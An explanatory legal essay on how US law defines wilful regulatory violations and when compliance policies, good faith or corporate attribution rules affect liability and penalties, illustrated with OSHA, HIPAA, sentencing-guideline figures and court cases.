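# Good-Faith and Reasonable-Policy Defences to Findings of Wilful Violation

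## How regulators grade fault, and where a compliance policy can count

A firm can break regulatory laws, such as those on workplace safety, medical privacy and the preparation of tax returns, without meaning to. Many of these laws therefore grade their penalties by the violator's state of mind. The heaviest penalties usually fall on wilful violations ("willful" in US texts). Depending on the law, "wilful" can mean anything from intending the act to knowing that the act is illegal. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists punishing "willful and egregious violators" first among the things civil penalties let agencies do (*Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2026).

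A firm accused of a wilful violation often responds that it had a policy against the conduct, or that it honestly believed it was complying. Depending on the setting, this response can defeat the accusation, count only if the firm proves it, or only lower the fine. The question now matters to developers of advanced AI systems too, since some of them publish safety frameworks (protocols for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models) and legislators have begun to attach duties to those documents.

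### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank states of mind from no fault to deliberate wrongdoing. Suppose a factory runs a press for a shift without the guard that the law requires.

Under strict liability, the employer is liable because the press ran unguarded, whatever anyone knew or could have known. Negligence requires a lapse in ordinary care, such as failing to notice that the guard had been working loose for weeks when a routine inspection would have caught it. Recklessness, or reckless disregard, means going ahead despite a known or obvious high risk of breaking the law. A foreman is reckless if he has heard that guards of this make keep falling off and starts the press without looking. He acts knowingly if he sees the guard lying on the floor and starts the press anyway, and intentionally if he takes the guard off himself to speed up the line.

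Knowledge is an ambiguous grade of fault, because a foreman may know that a safety guard is missing but not that the law requires one. Laws differ on whether "wilful" covers him.

Few statutes use all five levels of fault. California's law on age signals, under which operating systems and app stores tell apps roughly how old a user is, has penalties for only two. At the start of 2026, section 1798.503 of the California Civil Code set penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one. A violation affecting 1,000 children could therefore cost a firm up to $2.5 million if the state's Attorney General can show negligence, or up to $7.5 million if the Attorney General can show intent. A firm that breaks the law without negligence still faces an injunction, but no penalty under this section. The section has no separate grade for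 recklessness, so a court would have to treat a reckless violation as either negligent or intentional.

### What a wilful finding changes

The most visible effect of a wilful finding is a larger fine. For 2026, OSHA (2026), the US workplace-safety regulator, lists penalties of $1,085 to $16,550 for a serious violation, meaning one that could kill or badly injure someone, and $11,823 to $165,514 for a wilful one. The wilful maximum is ten times higher, and the wilful minimum is set by statute, while OSHA derives the serious minimum from its own policy on discounts. A large gap remains after discounts for small employers. For a firm with 20 or fewer employees, OSHA can cut the penalty by 80 percent for a serious wilful violation and by 70 percent for an ordinary serious one, which would reduce the two maximums to about $33,100 and $4,965.

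The two maximums and the wilful minimum are unchanged from 2025, but OSHA updated the serious minimum to reflect the larger discounts it adopted in July 2025. The White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled the annual inflation adjustment in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* because the government shutdown left the country without the October 2025 inflation figure that the adjustment requires.

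HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of health records, grades fault on a finer scale. *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), gives the definitions. The *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), from HHS, the health department that enforces the law, lists the current amounts. The regulation caps the yearly total for identical violations at $2,190,294 in every tier. But as Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) points out, HHS announced in 2019 that it would use its enforcement discretion to apply much lower caps to all but the worst tier, and it has never added those caps to the inflation tables.

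| Tier | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Yearly cap announced in 2019 (unindexed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm did not know, and reasonable diligence would not have told it | $145 | $73,011 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

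The lowest tier imposes strict liability with a small penalty. The second is broader than its name suggests, because "reasonable cause" includes cases where the firm knew it was violating the rule but did not act with wilful neglect. A clinic that has too many patients' requests for their records to answer on time might belong there if it knows it is late and is working through them. Wilful neglect means "conscious, intentional failure or reckless indifference" to the obligation, so recklessness is enough to make a violation wilful under HIPAA. The firm's conduct after the violation separates the top two tiers. The 30 days run from the date the firm knew of the violation or, with reasonable diligence, would have known.

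A continuing HIPAA violation counts as a new violation each day, so the penalty for one left uncorrected for 30 days is at least $4,350 in the lowest tier and reaches the full yearly cap of $2.19 million in the highest.

A wilful finding can also lengthen the period for which a firm is liable. Under the federal statute on wage claims, as published by FindLaw, workers have two years to sue for unpaid overtime, or three if the violation was wilful. For an employer that has underpaid steadily for years, the extra year adds 50% to the back pay owed. Legislatures choose whether to add such an extension. Under HIPAA, HHS has six years to act whatever the degree of fault.

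Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer commits a crime if its wilful violation of a safety standard kills a worker, but faces only civil penalties if the violation was merely careless. HIPAA also makes it a crime to knowingly obtain or disclose health information in breach of its rules. Once a court has imposed a criminal penalty for such an act, HHS may not impose a civil penalty for it.

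When a HIPAA penalty becomes final, HHS must notify the public, the appropriate medical or professional organisation and the licensing agency, and give the reason for the penalty. This duty applies whether or not the violation was wilful. In practice, a wilful finding makes the notice much harder to avoid, because a firm that corrects a non-wilful violation in time owes no penalty, so HHS has none to report.

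### Three ways a policy can matter

A compliance policy can be evidence about state of mind, a defence in its own right, or a ground for a smaller penalty. The same policy may serve in all three roles, which differ in who has to prove what and how much the firm gains if it succeeds.

Where the government must prove wilfulness, a firm can use its compliance policy to contest that claim. The firm argues that because it trained its staff and audited their work, it neither intended the breach nor was indifferent to it. It only has to leave the tribunal unpersuaded that the breach was wilful, and does not have to prove that the policy was good. If the firm succeeds, it avoids a finding of wilful violation but may still be liable for an ordinary one.

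Once the government has proved a violation, a firm relying on a defence must prove further facts to avoid a penalty. HIPAA bars any civil penalty if the firm proves that the violation was not due to wilful neglect and that it corrected the problem within 30 days, or within any longer period HHS allows. A compliance policy helps with both requirements, because written controls are evidence against neglect and monitoring helps the firm find problems in time to correct them. Under other statutes, having reasonable procedures is itself the defence, and tribunals must decide what counts as reasonable.

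In practice, these two roles differ in who bears the burden of proof. The Social Security Administration's *The hearing and burden of proof* shows the usual division in US civil penalty hearings. The accused party must prove its affirmative defences and any mitigating circumstances, and the agency must prove everything else, both by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). If the evidence on whether staff followed a policy is evenly balanced, the firm wins on that point when the agency has to prove wilfulness, but loses when the firm has to prove a procedures defence. The gap is wider in a criminal case, because the prosecution must prove the mental element beyond reasonable doubt.

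The HIPAA hearing rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces under the heading *The hearing*, places the burden of proof on the firm for four matters, including its affirmative defences and any challenge to the amount of the penalty under the sections that contain the four tiers. Read literally, the rule seems to require a clinic to prove that it belongs in a lower tier, which would make an argument about state of mind much more like a defence.

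Under California's age-signal law, an operating-system provider or app store that makes a good-faith effort to comply, taking into account available technology and reasonable technical limitations, is not liable for a wrong age signal or for what an app developer does after receiving a signal. The provision does not specify who must prove good faith, but courts commonly place that burden on whoever claims an exception. App developers have no such exception, so even one with an excellent policy would have to argue that its breach was neither intentional nor negligent.

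The weakest role for a policy is to reduce the penalty after the firm has lost on liability. The best-known example is in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which federal judges consult when they sentence a convicted organisation. The calculation begins with a base fine, which is the greatest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the organisation's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score. Every organisation starts at 5 points and loses 3 if it had an effective compliance and ethics programme at the time of the offence. A score of 5 carries multipliers of 1.00 and 2.00, and a score of 2 carries 0.40 and 0.80. On a base fine of $10 million, with no other adjustments:

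- without an effective programme (score 5), the range is $10 million to $20 million;
- with one (score 2), it is $4 million to $8 million.

The programme reduces the fine by 60 percent, but the organisation is still convicted. For offences from 1 November 2026 onwards, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) adjust the fine table for inflation, raising the base fine for one offence level from $10 million to $15 million.

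An organisation loses the 3-point reduction if it unreasonably delayed reporting the offence after learning of it, and usually loses it if a senior person took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. Senior involvement also adds points to the score, and larger organisations receive more. If a top executive took part in a company of 5,000 people, the score rises from 5 to 10 and the range on the same $10 million base becomes $20 million to $40 million. A company can still keep the reduction despite senior involvement if its compliance officers report directly to the board and had no part in the offence, the programme detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company reported it promptly.

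Candour can reduce a fine more than a compliance programme does. An organisation that reports itself promptly, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility loses 5 points, which takes a score of 5 down to zero and the fine range to between $500,000 and $2 million. The multiplier table stops at zero, so an effective programme would not lower the range further. In such a case, the programme helps by finding the offence early enough for the organisation to report it.

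Very few organisations have ever received the 3 points. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) counted 11 among the 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and found that 89.6 percent of offenders had no programme at all. In fiscal 2025, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, judges applied the fine formula to 36 organisations, one of which had an effective programme. Two thirds of the organisations sentenced that year had fewer than 50 employees, and the formula did not apply to most of them. The data also leave out every company that avoided conviction through a non-prosecution or deferred-prosecution agreement, a group likely to include many of the firms with good programmes. The low counts therefore do not show that programmes are worthless, but they do suggest that a firm still relying on its policy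 at sentencing has probably left it too late.

### A tax firm with three incomplete files

Suppose a tax firm prepares returns for clients who claim credits that only some taxpayers qualify for. Its written policy requires preparers to check each client's eligibility and document the check in the file. The law requires the same documented check and punishes a wilful failure more heavily than a careless one. An inspector goes through 1,000 files and finds three without a documented check.

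The Treasury regulation published by Tax Notes as *Tax return preparer due diligence requirements for certain tax returns and claims* penalises preparers who determine a client's eligibility for credits such as the child tax credit without meeting its due-diligence requirements.

The facts could differ in two ways. In the first, a partner knew that the three files had no documented check and let the returns go out. In the second, no partner knew, but nobody had ever enforced the policy. Nobody reviewed files or chased missing forms, and the other 997 files are complete only because individual preparers were conscientious.

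The failure rate is 0.3 percent in both cases, but where the partner knew, the 997 complete files are no evidence of what that partner thought about the other three. The policy may even hurt the firm, since it shows that the partner had been told what the law required. Much then depends on whether the partner's knowledge counts as the firm's.

For the firm with the unenforced policy, the dispute is about how serious its fault was. Failing to supervise looks like negligence. To prove recklessness, the regulator would have to show a high risk of violations that was known or obvious, and three failures in 1,000 suggest that the risk was low. The regulator's best reply is that the firm did not know whether there were three failures or 300, because it never looked. That reply is stronger if someone had warned the partners that preparers were skipping checks. It is stronger still if the law makes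 the policy a defence, because the firm must then prove that it maintained its procedures, and its only evidence is the written policy and the good habits of its staff.

Existing tax law makes a similar distinction. When an employee is penalised for an unreasonable position on a client's return, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) extends the penalty to the firm only on specified grounds. These include that a member of the firm's principal management took part in the conduct or knew of it, and that the firm failed to provide reasonable and appropriate procedures for reviewing the position.

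## What makes a violation wilful

Whether the tax firm's three incomplete files amount to a wilful violation depends on which law the firm broke. US courts read "wilful" differently from one statute to the next, and the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) repeated an old description of it as a "word of many meanings". Four of those meanings matter most to regulated firms. The easiest for a regulator to prove is intending to do the act that breaks the rule, and the hardest is knowing that the act was illegal. The other two are in between, and under both, some form of recklessness can take the place of knowledge.

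### Intending the act

In 1989 and 1990 Jacob Wonsover, a stockbroker at Paine Webber, opened accounts for nineteen supposed shareholders in a small company called Gil-Med Industries and sold 924,000 of its shares for them. Nobody had registered those shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, so selling them was illegal unless an exemption applied. The names had come from Gil-Med's chief executive, who controlled the shares. Some of the shareholders did not exist, and fourteen of the nineteen gave Gil-Med's headquarters as their address. The SEC found that Wonsover's violations were wilful and suspended him for six months.

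Wonsover replied that he had followed his firm's procedure. He had sent every sale to Paine Webber's Restricted Stock Department, which he said had approved them all after contacting Gil-Med's transfer agent, lawyers and auditors. The D.C. Circuit upheld his suspension in *Wonsover v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2000). It held that "willfully" in the statute on disciplining brokers means "intentionally committing the act which constitutes the violation", and that a broker can act wilfully without knowing that he is breaking a rule. The judges also refused to let Wonsover rely on the department's clearance in place of his own inquiry. Paine Webber's own manual gave the broker the main responsibility for preventing illegal sales.

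A reasonable inquiry might have meant that Wonsover committed no violation at all, because the exemption he claimed covers a broker who makes one and finds no sign that the seller is fronting for the issuer. His inquiry fell far short. When the department hesitated, he called repeatedly to press for approval and falsely said that the shareholders were poor and needed the money. The court thought these facts would prove wilfulness even under a test of subjective recklessness, so the case does not show how the court's definition would apply to a careful broker. Read literally, the definition is harsh, because someone who takes every precaution and still intentionally does the forbidden act has acted wilfully.

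According to the law firm Sidley (2019), the SEC for years included findings of wilfulness in its settlements and cited *Wonsover* for them. Such a finding lets the SEC impose certain administrative sanctions and can trigger a statutory disqualification, which restricts a person's work in the securities industry. *Willfulness in a Post Robare World* (2020), an article in a Fordham law journal, argues that the *Wonsover* standard in practice required the SEC to show no more than negligence.

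The article's title refers to the case that set a limit, which concerned the Robare Group, an investment adviser in Houston. Under an arrangement that began in 2004, Fidelity paid the firm when the firm's clients bought certain funds on Fidelity's platform. The payments came to about $400,000 between 2005 and 2013, or 2.5 percent of the firm's revenue. They gave the firm a reason to steer clients towards those funds, a conflict it had to disclose on Form ADV, which advisers file with the SEC. The firm did not mention the arrangement there until December 2011 and did not explain it adequately until at least April 2014.

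In *The Robare Group, Ltd. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that a negligent omission is not wilful under section 207 of the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC had found the firm and its two owners negligent, and accepted that they had not meant to deceive anyone. It still found their omissions wilful because the owners had chosen the wording of the forms and filed them on purpose, and it argued that their good faith was irrelevant. The court disagreed. Section 207 makes it unlawful "willfully to omit" a material fact, which is different from wilfully filing a form that turns out to lack one. The SEC therefore had to show that at least one owner subjectively intended to leave the information out. The court reasoned that an act cannot be both negligent and intentional, although extreme recklessness may count as a lesser form of intent. It upheld the negligence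 findings, rejected the findings of wilfulness and told the SEC to reconsider the sanctions, which had included $50,000 penalties for the firm and for each owner.

Even where "wilful" means only intending the act, the intention required depends on how the statute describes the act. Someone who sells unregistered shares need only intend to sell them, but wilfully omitting a fact requires an intention to omit it, so a firm's controls can help to show that the omission was an oversight. This matters for compliance law, which imposes many duties to file, train and check. It is uncertain how far the reasoning extends beyond section 207, because both sides in *Robare* agreed that the *Wonsover* definition applied and the court assumed that it did without deciding the point.

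### Knowing that the act is unlawful

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without reporting it. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, Ratzlaf bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

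Structuring means splitting up a transaction to avoid a bank's report, and anyone "willfully violating" the ban on it faced up to five years in prison. Ratzlaf admitted that he had done this, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four because the trial judge had told the jury that it did not need to find that he knew structuring was illegal. The majority reasoned that the ban already required a purpose of evading the reports, so "willfully" had to require something more. It also pointed out that people structure for reasons that are not sinister, such as a fear that a report of a large deposit will attract burglars. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring later in 1994, but the Court kept using the definition of "willfully" as acting with knowledge that the conduct is illegal.

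In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Sillasse Bryan's conviction for dealing in firearms without a federal licence, although prosecutors had no evidence that he knew he needed one. Bryan had used stand-in buyers in Ohio to obtain pistols he could not have bought himself, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. The Court held that it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know which law it broke. It distinguished *Ratzlaf* and *Cheek*, a tax case that required knowledge of the specific legal duty. The Court reasoned that both cases involved highly technical statutes that could trap people who thought they were doing nothing wrong.

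*Bryan* also shows how "knowingly" and "wilfully" can differ within a single statute. The gun law punished some offences if the offender acted knowingly, which the Court took to mean knowing the facts, and others only if the offender acted wilfully. On this reading, a foreman who starts a press after seeing that its guard is missing acts knowingly, but he acts wilfully only if he also knows that running it without a guard is against the law.

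Under this standard, a compliance manual can help prove wilfulness or rebut it. Staff trained on a manual that states the rule will struggle to claim that they had never heard of it, but a manual that gets the rule wrong may explain why they honestly thought they were complying. Legal advice can have the same effect. The majority in *Ratzlaf* noted that good-faith reliance on a lawyer might negate the intent required for the neighbouring reporting offences.

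### Knowledge or reckless disregard

In the leading case on this standard, the company's policy was itself the violation. Trans World Airlines (TWA) did not let pilots serve as captains after they turned 60. Captains who lost their post through illness, or even incompetence, could transfer to a job as flight engineer without bidding for it, but those who lost it by turning 60 had to bid for a vacancy before their birthday, and TWA retired them if none came up. Three captains sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which doubles damages for a wilful violation.

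In *Trans World Airlines v. Thurston* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the transfer policy broke the law but that the violation was not wilful, so the captains could not get double damages. It held that a violation is wilful if the employer knew that the Act prohibited its conduct or showed reckless disregard for whether it did. The captains had argued that an employer acts wilfully if it merely knows that the Act might apply. Employers have to post notices about the Act, so that test would have doubled the damages in almost every case.

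TWA avoided a finding of wilfulness because of how its managers had arrived at its transfer policy; the policy itself was poor evidence of care. Soon after Congress amended the Act in 1978, the managers met their lawyers, concluded that the existing retirement plan was unlawful and drew up a new one. They consulted the pilots' union and went ahead despite its opposition. The managers and lawyers seem to have concentrated on whether anyone over 60 could work in the cockpit and to have overlooked the transfer rules, and no lawyer had warned TWA that those rules discriminated. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court again described the policy as discriminatory on its face and TWA's violation as not wilful.

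In *McLaughlin v. Richland Shoe Co* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the test to overtime claims, where a wilful violation gives workers a third year in which to sue. A trial judge had ordered a shoe manufacturer to pay seven mechanics $11,084.26, and had applied the longer period because a company vice president admitted knowing that the overtime law governed the firm's pay system. By then even the Labor Department thought the judge's test too loose. It proposed treating a violation as wilful if the employer realised that the law might apply and had no reasonable basis for believing that it was complying.

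The majority rejected this as well, since it would let a court find wilfulness based on mere negligence, or perhaps on an honest mistake. It explained in a footnote that an employer does not act wilfully if it works out its legal duty reasonably, or even if it does so unreasonably but not recklessly. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Richland Shoe had been reckless.

Justice Marshall, writing for three dissenters, would have found a violation wilful where the employer knew of an appreciable possibility that the law covered it and failed to take steps reasonably calculated to resolve the doubt. He argued that the reasons for a demanding standard in *Thurston* did not apply, because double damages punish an employer, whereas an extra year of back pay only gives workers more of what the employer already owed them. The majority answered that the ordinary meaning of "wilful" excludes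 negligence, whatever the consequences. The Court later applied the majority's test to the credit-reporting law in *Safeco* (2007).

Marshall's test would have required a firm with doubts about the law to have some procedure for settling them. Under the majority's test, a firm that never checks can still avoid a finding of wilfulness, unless the risk of breaking the law was so obvious that ignoring it was reckless. A sensible process for working out what the law requires is therefore enough to protect a firm that gets the law wrong, but not strictly necessary.

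### Deliberately avoiding knowledge

Where a law requires knowledge, a firm might hope to protect itself by not finding out. The doctrine of wilful blindness blocks that route by treating some people who avoided the truth as if they had known it. The Supreme Court set out the test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw also reproduces. Two conditions apply:

- the defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists;
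- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply deep fryers to the American firm Sunbeam. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer made by SEB, a French manufacturer with a US patent on the design, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB's products sold there carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

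SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. Inducement requires knowing that the acts infringe, but the appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court found that test too weak but upheld the verdict, because a jury could conclude that Pentalpha had believed a patent was likely and had taken steps to avoid learning of it. The legal opinion Pentalpha had obtained became some of the strongest evidence against it, rather than a sign of diligence, because Pentalpha had not told the lawyer that it had copied SEB's product.

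Wilful blindness is narrower than recklessness because the firm must also take steps to avoid learning the truth. The doctrine therefore adds little where reckless disregard is enough to make a violation wilful. It matters mainly where the law requires actual knowledge, and a mere failure to investigate is not enough in those cases.

### Intentional disregard or plain indifference

US workplace-safety law does not define "wilful", so the courts have defined it as a voluntary act done with either intentional disregard of the law's requirements or plain indifference to them. To prove intentional disregard, the Labor Department must show that the employer had a heightened awareness of the rule and consciously disregarded it, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), the independent tribunal that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations. Plain indifference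 covers an employer who may not have known the rule but would not have cared if told about it.

OSHRC has explained that a violation is not wilful if the employer tried in good faith to follow the standard or remove the danger, even if its efforts were "not entirely effective or complete". The test is objective, so the employer's belief about the facts or the meaning of the standard must have been reasonable in the circumstances.

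Suppose the factory fits its press with a guard, trains the operators to use it and inspects it every month, but the guard leaves a slightly wider gap than the standard allows. The employer has broken the rule and will pay the penalty for an ordinary violation. If the maintenance team measured the gap but reasonably misread the standard, the violation is not wilful. An employer who knew the permitted gap but thought the rule overcautious would not have this defence.

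Dayton Tire operated a tyre plant in Oklahoma City and hired another company to maintain its machines. In 1989 OSHA issued a standard on locking off the power during maintenance, which required more rigorous training for workers who service machines than for those who only operate them. Dayton's safety manager reviewed the jobs in the plant and decided that none of Dayton's own employees needed the more rigorous training. His successor, Kelley Mattocks, looked over the assessment in 1992 and agreed, but it was wrong. In October 1993 a machine started unexpectedly and fatally injured a Dayton employee. OSHA later alleged 107 wilful violations, 98 of them for failing to train individual workers.

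The case took until 2010 to get through OSHRC, which found that Mattocks had either known the assessment was wrong or chosen not to find out. It affirmed nearly all the violations as wilful and set a penalty of $1.975 million. In the D.C. Circuit's *Dayton Tire v. Secretary of Labor* (2012), the court threw out the wilful finding. OSHRC had relied on five warnings, and the judges went through them in turn:

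- When employees questioned their classification, and again when the parent company's safety director urged plants to revisit their practices, Mattocks asked supervisors whether any jobs had changed. None said so.
- An OSHA inspector who raised concerns in 1993 specialised in health, and her own supervisor had discounted her view.
- After the death, Mattocks carried out some review of the standard and again concluded that the plant complied.
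- When a second OSHA inspector went through the alleged violations with her, she did nothing before the citation arrived. The court replied that an employer may hold a good-faith opinion that differs from an inspector's.

The court called this "negligence at most". Mattocks could have done more, it said, but "she did not do nothing". It contrasted her with employers it had found plainly indifferent, including one whose own safety engineer had repeatedly reported hundreds of violations. The ruling is generous to Dayton, given how many people had asked Mattocks to look again. The burden of proof partly explains the outcome. An employer whose belief was careless may not qualify for the good-faith rule, but the Labor Department must still prove disregard or indifference, and carelessness is not enough to prove either.

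The 11th Circuit reached the opposite result in *Fluor Daniel v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2002). Fluor Daniel, an engineering company with about 30,000 employees, did maintenance and construction work at a General Electric site in Alabama that produced phosgene, a poisonous gas. OSHA's rules required employers to provide respirators for emergencies. General Electric gave them to its own workers, but Fluor Daniel's policy was for its workers to evacuate instead. In May 1996 phosgene escaped into a building where Fluor Daniel's employees were working without respirators. Eleven went to hospital, and eight stayed overnight.

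A member of Fluor Daniel's safety group had asked for respirators as early as 1989, and the company had refused because of the evacuation policy. Fluor Daniel said it had believed its programme complied, and that inspectors had visited the site without objecting. The court found that no inspector had considered respirators in that building, and added that an inspector's silence is not approval in any case. It upheld the wilful finding and the $30,000 penalty.

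The judges relied on *Reich v. Trinity Industries* (11th Cir. 1994), in which an employer knew OSHA's noise standard but preferred its own programme. OSHRC had declined to find the violation wilful, largely because the employer sincerely believed its programme was better and nobody had shown that it harmed any workers. The 11th Circuit reversed, holding that an employer must follow the law even if it believes its own policy is wiser.

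The two appeals courts seem to disagree about good faith. In *Dayton Tire*, the D.C. Circuit treated a reasonable good-faith belief in compliance as a complete defence to a charge of wilful violation. The 11th Circuit wrote in *Fluor Daniel* that a company cannot defend itself by claiming good faith. The decisions are easier to reconcile on their facts than in their language, because Mattocks thought Dayton's plant was following the standard, whereas OSHRC found that Fluor Daniel's officials knew they were not complying. Both courts would presumably find a violation wilful if the employer understood the rule but followed its own policy instead. The harder case is a firm that reasonably but mistakenly believes its policy satisfies the rule. The choice of court could matter for that firm, and the statute lets any employer appeal to the D.C. Circuit, as Dayton did from Oklahoma.

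### The tax firm under each meaning

The table compares the two earlier versions of the tax firm, one with an unenforced policy and one with a partner who knew, with a third that trained its preparers and reviewed their files but still failed to catch three missing checks. We assume that the preparers forgot the checks and that a partner's knowledge counts as the firm's, although whether it does is a separate question.

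| Meaning of "wilful" | Policy enforced, three slips | Policy never enforced, no partner knew | Partner knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intending the act, if the act is filing an unchecked return | Wilful | Wilful | Wilful |
| Intending the act, if the act is omitting the check | Not wilful | Not wilful | Wilful |
| Knowing that the act is unlawful | Not wilful | Not wilful | Wilful if the partner knew that the law required the check |
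| Knowledge or reckless disregard | Not wilful | Wilful only if the risk was high and either known or obvious | Wilful |
| Intentional disregard or plain indifference | Not wilful | Arguable | Wilful |

If the law forbids wilfully filing an unchecked return, the firm's policy does not affect whether the violation is wilful. The preparers meant to file the returns, whether the firm reviewed every file or none. Its controls might still earn it a lighter sanction. If the law instead forbids wilfully omitting the check, a firm that enforced its policy has a good defence, but so does a firm that did not, because preparers who forget the check do not intend to omit it.

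Under the workplace-safety standard, the policy can decide the case. The firm that trained and reviewed made the kind of effort the good-faith rule protects, and three misses in 1,000 files show only that the effort was incomplete. The firm that wrote a policy and forgot about it is in a weaker position than Dayton Tire, because Mattocks asked her supervisors whether anything had changed and these partners asked nobody. In the partners' favour, nobody had warned them, and the D.C. Circuit has set a high bar for plain indifference.

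An ignored warning would help the regulator prove plain indifference as well as recklessness. If a partner believes the warning and cancels a planned review of the files to avoid seeing the proof, the firm has probably met both conditions for wilful blindness, and a court could treat the partner as having known.

When the partner already knows about the three files, the policy does not help under any meaning of "wilful". The partner's best remaining argument is ignorance of the law. This could work only where the statute requires knowledge of illegality, and the firm's policy would make that ignorance hard to believe.

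## Whose state of mind counts in a company

The comparison of the tax firm's cases assumed that a partner's knowledge counts as the firm's. A company can know or intend things only through people, so every legal system needs rules of attribution to determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. If a preparer's knowledge counts, a sound policy can fail to protect the firm, because one preparer who deliberately skips a check can make the firm a wilful violator, however carefully it trained her. If only the partners' knowledge counts, her knowledge does not make the firm a wilful violator, even if it supervised her badly.

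### An employee who disobeys the policy

Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions to the city. It asked suppliers to give it 1 percent of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to favour suppliers that paid and to buy less from those that did not. This agreement was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

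One of the hotels belonged to Western International Hotels, whose president testified that such pressure was against company policy. The hotel's manager and his assistant said they had twice told the purchasing agent to take no part. The agent confirmed this, but admitted he had threatened a supplier anyway because he was angry at its representative.

In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld Western International's conviction even though the manager had been acquitted. It applied vicarious liability, under which a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment. The trial judge had defined that scope as acting on the company's behalf in the employee's general line of work, and had told the jury that the company was responsible even if the employee broke its instructions or stated policies.

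The court reasoned mostly from incentives. Owners press managers for profit and managers press their staff, so employees are unlikely to take seriously a general instruction to obey antitrust law when obeying it costs money. The company keeps the gains from a violation, and in a large, decentralised business it is hard to find the individuals responsible. The court thought the threat of convicting the company would push its owners and managers to make their policies work.

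The Ninth Circuit added that a company could not avoid liability by issuing general instructions unless it enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The general rule the court announced has no exception for firms that do enforce their policies, though a defendant might read this passage as creating one. The court also said that courts impose this kind of liability more readily where the offence requires no specific intent, as under most of the Sherman Act. *Hilton Hotels* therefore left some doubt about whether an employee's wilfulness would count as the company's.

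### Adding up what different employees know

Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 large cash withdrawals from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, but it reported none of these until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies for wilfully failing to report the withdrawals, but acquitted McDonough and the branch's two former head tellers.

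The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew in the course of the job. She also instructed them on the collective-knowledge doctrine, under which the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew, so that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that the doctrine allowed a jury to convict a company merely for having poor internal communications.

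In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the conviction and called the collective-knowledge instruction "not only proper but necessary". The court reasoned that large companies divide tasks and information among many people, and that a company should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all the relevant information.

The bank's objection is serious. Suppose one employee knows that withdrawals using several cheques must be added together, and another knows how McDonough withdraws his money. Neither has any reason to suspect a violation. Combining their knowledge attributes to the bank a belief that nobody held, on the ground that somebody would have held it if the two had talked. But failing to make sure that they talked is normally negligence, which is two levels of fault below knowledge.

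Defenders of the collective knowledge doctrine can reply that, without it, a company could divide its work so that no single employee learns enough to make the company liable. Wilful blindness already covers managers who do this to avoid confirming a fact they think probable. Collective knowledge would still help a prosecutor who suspected such a plan but could not prove it, but it would also reach companies that were only disorganised.

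*Bank of New England* is narrower than its language suggests, because the judge let the jury combine employees' knowledge but not their intent. To conclude that the bank's failure was wilful, the jury still had to find either that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an organisation was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The prosecution also had evidence that individuals knew. A former teller testified that one head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker trying to avoid the reports.

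Other courts have been warier of combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit threw out a verdict because the trial judge had let the jury do this. The court objected that the jury could find a guilty state of mind by adding together pieces of innocent knowledge.

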